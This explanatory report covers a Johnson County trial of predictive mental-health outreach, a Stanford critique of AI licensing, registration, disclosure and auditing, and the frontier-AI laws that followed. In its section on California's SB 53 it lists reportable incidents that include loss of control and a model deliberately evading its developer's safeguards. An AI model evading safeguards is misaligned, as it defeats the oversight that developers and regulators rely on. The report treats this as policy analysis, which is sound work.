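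US law has since become less favorable to race-conscious decisions. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions, which it still allowed in limited forms when Corbett-Davies and Goel wrote in 2018. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which can prohibit unjustified racial disparities, even unintentional ones. Neither the ruling nor the order addresses score thresholds for social services, but together they make adjusting by race riskier and reduce federal pressure to correct disparities at all.

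The legal risk depends heavily on the groups involved. San Jose's model compared neighborhoods by income and the DonorsChoose model compared schools by poverty, and US constitutional law does not apply the strict scrutiny to either category that it applies to race. Among the four programs in the 2021 study, Johnson County's faces the most serious legal risk.

### Did the Johnson County predictions help anyone?

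Johnson County also ran a randomized trial of its outreach, which Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*. The county's mobile crisis team could contact 100 extra people a month, first by phone and then at their door. The researchers randomly assigned eligible people to a group that could receive this outreach or to a control group with only the existing services. They also split both groups into three tiers by predicted risk, because they suspected that people at the highest risk might need more than the team could offer.

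The highest-risk tier had 276 people in the outreach group and 232 in the control group. (The preprint's text gives a total of 3,221 people across all tiers, but its table of group sizes adds up to 1,523.) Over the following year, 16% of this tier's control group used the county mental health center's services, and outreach raised use by 10.8 percentage points (p = 0.002). This was the clearest benefit, and it suggests people at the highest risk respond to an offer of help.

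The effect on returns to jail was much less certain. In the control group, 51% returned to jail, confirming that the model could identify people at high risk. Outreach lowered the share by an estimated 3.7 points, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.41). The standard error was 4.5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 5. Arrests fell by 6 points (p = 0.10) and time in jail by nearly 12 days (p = 0.08), which is encouraging but not conclusive. In the lower-risk tiers, the effects on arrests and jail were small and inconsistent.

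The pandemic made the results harder to interpret. Monthly jail bookings fell by about 40%, and the team replaced its door visits with letters. Among people with at least six months of follow-up before the pandemic, the estimated fall in jail bookings was larger, at 5.4 points, but still not significant.

The county had not yet adjusted the model for fairness. Rodolfa and colleagues wrote that they would add the adjustment as they worked toward regular use. They also did not report the effects of outreach separately by race, so the trial can't show whether a call helps white and non-white people equally.

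## What is the AI regulatory alignment problem, and has its warning held up?

Johnson County could test its outreach on some people before relying on it. Lawmakers who regulate AI can rarely run a trial like that, so they must judge in advance whether a rule will reduce the harm it targets. In 2023, senators and AI companies were calling for licenses, registries and audits. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) warned lawmakers against rushing into these measures.

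That Stanford brief is seven pages long. A year later, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) made the full argument in the *George Washington Law Review*. The same eleven people wrote both, with Neel Guha and Christie Lawrence as lead authors and Rodolfa fourth. The others include computer scientists, law professors and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court.

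### Two ways for a rule to go wrong

Regulatory mismatch occurs when a rule fails to reduce the harm it targets. In the brief, Guha and colleagues give the example of the 80 percent rule, a rough test for discrimination that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission applies to hiring. Under the rule, a company that hires 50% of applicants from the majority group should hire at least 40% of those from a protected group. The commission meant this as guidance, but if a company programs an algorithm to meet the figure every time, the rule becomes something close to a quota, which US discrimination law disfavors. Adjusting score thresholds by race raises a similar problem. In the article, Guha and colleagues add that developers often satisfy the rule by deleting data that correlate with race or sex, which may include the best predictors of job performance.

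A mismatch can also come from a technical setting. Differential privacy adds random noise to data so that nobody can learn much about any one person. The protection depends on two numbers chosen by whoever applies it, and it almost disappears if they are set high enough. If a law required differential privacy without limiting those numbers, a company could comply while giving people almost no protection.

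Value conflict occurs when a rule serves one goal at the expense of another. The paper's main example is the conflict between protecting privacy and measuring bias. An agency can't compare a program's errors by race unless it knows people's race, but under the Privacy Act of 1974, federal agencies must collect as little personal data as they can. When an executive order required agencies to assess racial equity in their programs, 21 of 25 agencies reported that data problems hindered the work. The recall adjustments in the fairness studies depend on the same kind of personal data.

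The paper also considers whether anyone could carry out a proposed rule. Technical feasibility depends on whether the necessary methods exist, and institutional feasibility on whether government has the staff, authority and coordination it needs. The paper mostly sets aside political feasibility, meaning whether Congress could pass the rule. This limits the argument, as the paper acknowledges, because lawmakers sometimes choose a flawed rule when a better one has no chance of passing.

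### Disclosure and registration

Disclosure rules require developers or users of AI to publish information, such as where an agency uses AI, how well a system performs or why it made a decision. These rules face a technical obstacle because some of this information doesn't exist. Researchers have no agreed way to explain why a large model gave a particular answer, and developers can't reliably predict a system's effects before releasing it.

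Regulators also have to know what to ask for and be able to check the answers. The US government struggled to do this even for its own systems. A 2020 executive order told agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but at most half of the agencies with known uses did, and Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial recognition system. Similarly, after federal regulators gave up random checks of food labels, the accuracy of about 500,000 labels depended largely on the food industry.

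The value conflict in disclosure is between openness and other things people want from AI. Requiring an explanation for every decision could push a developer toward a simpler but less accurate model, and publishing the details of a content filter could help people get around it.

Registration gives the information to the government instead of the public, often with a ban on unregistered models. The regulator first has to decide which models to cover. Many proposals base this on a model's size or the amount of computation used to train it, on the assumption that bigger models are more dangerous. Guha and colleagues reply that smaller models keep catching up with larger ones, and that users can make a model more capable after its release by training it further or connecting it to other software.

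A registry could also receive far more entries than its staff could check. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than 120,000 of them when the paper was written. Companies may also design products to fall just below a threshold, as the chipmaker Nvidia did when it made slower chips in response to US export limits. Even a clear duty to register may achieve little without enforcement. In one sample of clinical trials, almost 55% broke federal rules on reporting results, and officials were reluctant to impose the available fines.

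Registration might even leave regulators knowing less, because heavy paperwork could discourage research by academics and open-source developers, who produce much of the public knowledge about large models. Values can also conflict, since rules that make hospitals slower to adopt AI may protect some patients but deprive others of better care.

### Licensing and auditing

A licensing rule requires a developer to get permission before building or releasing a system, so the regulator needs a standard for granting it. Car regulators can design crash tests because they know how people use cars. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, which makes an equivalent test hard to design. Developers also update their models often, and the regulator would have to decide which updates need a new license.

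The closest US precedent is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024. However, those devices have narrow medical uses, and the agency approved the first in 1995. An office that licensed general-purpose models would need expertise in many more fields, and need it quickly.

Guha and colleagues think licensing creates the most serious value conflict of the four, between safety and competition. Large companies can afford approval more easily than small ones. The median cost of bringing a new drug to market is $1.1 billion, according to one study. Strict licensing could therefore act as a partial ban and leave the most advanced AI to a few companies.

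Auditing rules require someone to check a system against a standard, but no agreed standard exists for most of the qualities lawmakers want from AI, such as fairness. New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software, then delayed enforcement twice while it worked out what the audits should measure. Good standards can take decades to develop. US agencies began researching automated fingerprint matching in 1967, but the government was not taking ten fingerprints at every visa office and US airport until 2008.

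The institutional obstacle is finding auditors who are both competent and independent. Health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit, but the company appears to have tightly limited what the auditor could examine. In a randomized trial in India, environmental auditors reported more truthfully when their pay did not come from the companies they were checking.

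Auditing can bring back the conflict between privacy and bias measurement, because an auditor checking for bias needs the personal data that a privacy audit might penalize a company for keeping. Audits are also expensive, particularly for small companies.

Later evidence from New York City supports these doubts. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The other 373 may not all have broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. But the law leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company has complied, which is a clear case of the problem Guha and colleagues described.

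The four categories also overlap, so a law's label is a poor guide to how demanding it will be. A registry becomes a form of disclosure if the government publishes its contents, and an audit becomes a form of licensing if the developer must pass it before release.

### Shared difficulties and four recommendations

All four kinds of rule must define the systems they cover, and a broad definition can include ordinary software. When New York City studied its own automated systems, officials worried that regulation would apply to "every calculator and Excel document". A narrow definition is easier to evade. In the brief, Guha and colleagues describe how a developer could train several models, each below a computing threshold, and combine their outputs.

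Government also lacks people who understand the technology. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government in 2022. Lawmakers therefore depend on the industry's advice, while the number of organizations lobbying on AI rose from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022. Some of the companies that supported licensing stood to gain from having fewer competitors. Similarly, Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, built its own auditing tool and then campaigned for the New York City law.

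The authors' first recommendation, adverse event reporting, addresses the lack of information. Developers and others would report harmful behavior by AI systems to a government office, which would pass each report to the responsible agency, or identify a regulatory gap if no agency was responsible. The FDA already collects reports about drugs this way. The authors also support "lightweight registration" so that officials can tell when several reports concern the same model.

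They also recommend that private auditors check companies' claims under government oversight. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the firms that audit public companies. They present this as a way to verify claims without drastically increasing government capacity, which seems optimistic. In 2022 the board inspected more than 200 audit firms and expected to find deficiencies in about 40% of the audits it reviewed. A similar body for AI would need many skilled staff, and the authors say government finds it difficult to hire them.

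The third recommendation is to strengthen existing agencies instead of creating a single AI regulator. At least eight federal agencies already regulate AI in their own fields, such as lending, housing and medical devices, and a new regulator would have to take over their powers or coordinate with them. The paper cites the Department of Homeland Security, which many critics, including some of its former officials, say made coordination between agencies worse.

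Finally, they want lawmakers to be open about trade-offs. If Congress requires AI to be fair, private, accurate and explainable without ranking those goals, companies and agency staff will have to rank them instead. The Los Angeles team took a similar view of fairness when it let the city choose between equal and proportional recall.

### Replies to the argument

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, accepts that conventional regulation has struggled with AI and that disclosure has drawbacks. But in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she argues that governments need a registry because they don't yet know what to regulate. Developers would confidentially tell the government about their most advanced models, including the data and computation they used, the tests they ran and the risks they know of, but they wouldn't have to meet any safety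 standard.

This partly answers the objection that computing thresholds don't track risk. Hadfield's threshold marks the point where government lacks knowledge, which may come well before or after the point where a model becomes dangerous. It does less to address the worry about evasion, so she would make business customers check that a model is registered, much as employers check that a new hire is allowed to work. If a serious risk emerged, the government could suspend the registration and quickly cut off the model's market. But the system might have to verify a model's status every time a customer's software used the model, and she acknowledges that the technical design is unsettled.

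Hadfield first made the proposal in July 2023 with Tim O'Reilly and Cuéllar, four months before Cuéllar co-signed the Stanford brief. Cuéllar's two positions are mostly compatible, because the brief objects to burdensome registration and supports a light version. They differ on penalties. A registry that can remove a model from the market has much of the power of a licensing office, even if registering is easy.

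Hadfield also proposes "regulatory markets", which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Government would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license competing private firms to work out how developers should achieve them. Each developer would choose a firm and follow its requirements. This goes further than the Stanford group's proposal for overseen auditors but has the same weakness, since developers would choose and pay the firms that regulate them. Hadfield answers that a firm would lose its whole business if the government revoked its license. That might work, but only if the government could tell when a firm was being too lenient.

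Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) accept the diagnosis but call for research that would make the rules workable. In *Position*, they cite the Stanford group's work and compare policy documents from the US, the EU and China with the available technical methods. They found, for instance, that governments had no way to verify whether a company was training a large model, and that no tests existed for many risks. Their call for research is a useful corrective, because a rule that is infeasible today may become feasible if governments pay for the missing methods.

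The article's discussion of biological weapons has held up worst. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that students without scientific training had used chatbots to get worrying information about pandemic viruses within an hour. Guha and colleagues compared some of the chatbots' answers with Wikipedia and found similar general pointers there. They concluded that the added risk from language models was unclear and that tighter control of laboratories might do more good.

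That was a reasonable view of the 2023 models, but the comparison did not cover practical help with experiments. From 2025, leading AI companies released some models with stronger biological safeguards because they could no longer rule out, based on their own tests, that the models would meaningfully help novices. UK government testers also found that models could outperform experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. These findings weaken the case against rules aimed at AI models. The case for controlling laboratories remains strong because those controls work whether someone learned from a chatbot or a textbook.

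### What lawmakers enacted

The laws that followed mostly avoided licensing, the option the Stanford group criticized most heavily, and relied on disclosure and incident reports.

| Law | Main duties for developers of advanced models | Closest regime or recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish safety frameworks and model reports; report serious incidents | Disclosure; adverse event reporting |
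| New York, RAISE Act | Register as a developer; publish safety frameworks; report serious incidents | Registration; disclosure; adverse event reporting |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | Auditing |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Notify the European Commission of the largest models; test them; report serious incidents | Registration; adverse event reporting |

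California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, comes closest to the group's advice. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the law's drafters followed a state policy report that favored gathering evidence and standardized disclosure over detailed controls. Cuéllar co-led that report, and Rishi Bommasani, another of the group's eleven authors, was one of its lead writers, which probably helps explain the resemblance.

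But the incident reporting is much narrower than the brief proposed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds of incident: model tampering that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materializes, a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A mistaken diagnosis by a medical AI system, one of the brief's own examples, would normally fall outside the law.

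Outsiders will also learn little from individual reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the state can share them with other parts of government, but they are exempt from its public records law. The conflict between openness and security that the article identified therefore limits what anyone can say about how the system is working. The law took effect in January 2026, and the state's first anonymized summary isn't due until 2027.

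New York and Illinois offer even less evidence, because their laws do not take effect until the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reported that New York had already opened registration for large developers. Those developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California, so a company may have to report the same event to two states on different schedules. Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of these developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Its audits should be the best test of whether the problems with New York City's audits recur.

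Lawmakers also adopted the computing thresholds that the Stanford group distrusted. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and California's law sets its threshold at 10^26. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue cutoff protects small companies from the costs that worried the group, but it could miss a small company with a powerful model. The group made the same objection to a 2023 Senate proposal, noting that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT.

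The EU's experience most strongly supports their warning about standards. The article noted that the AI Act relied on European standards bodies, which often take years to agree, to work out many of its requirements. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reported that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the standards weren't ready. The rules for general-purpose models went ahead, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

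In the US, Congress is now considering who should oversee auditors. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. It would not require outside evaluators to have a license. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already under discussion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording. The Stanford group warned about this kind of influence, where a company writes rules for its own industry. The group also recommended government oversight, which would be harder to carry out if evaluators didn't need a license.
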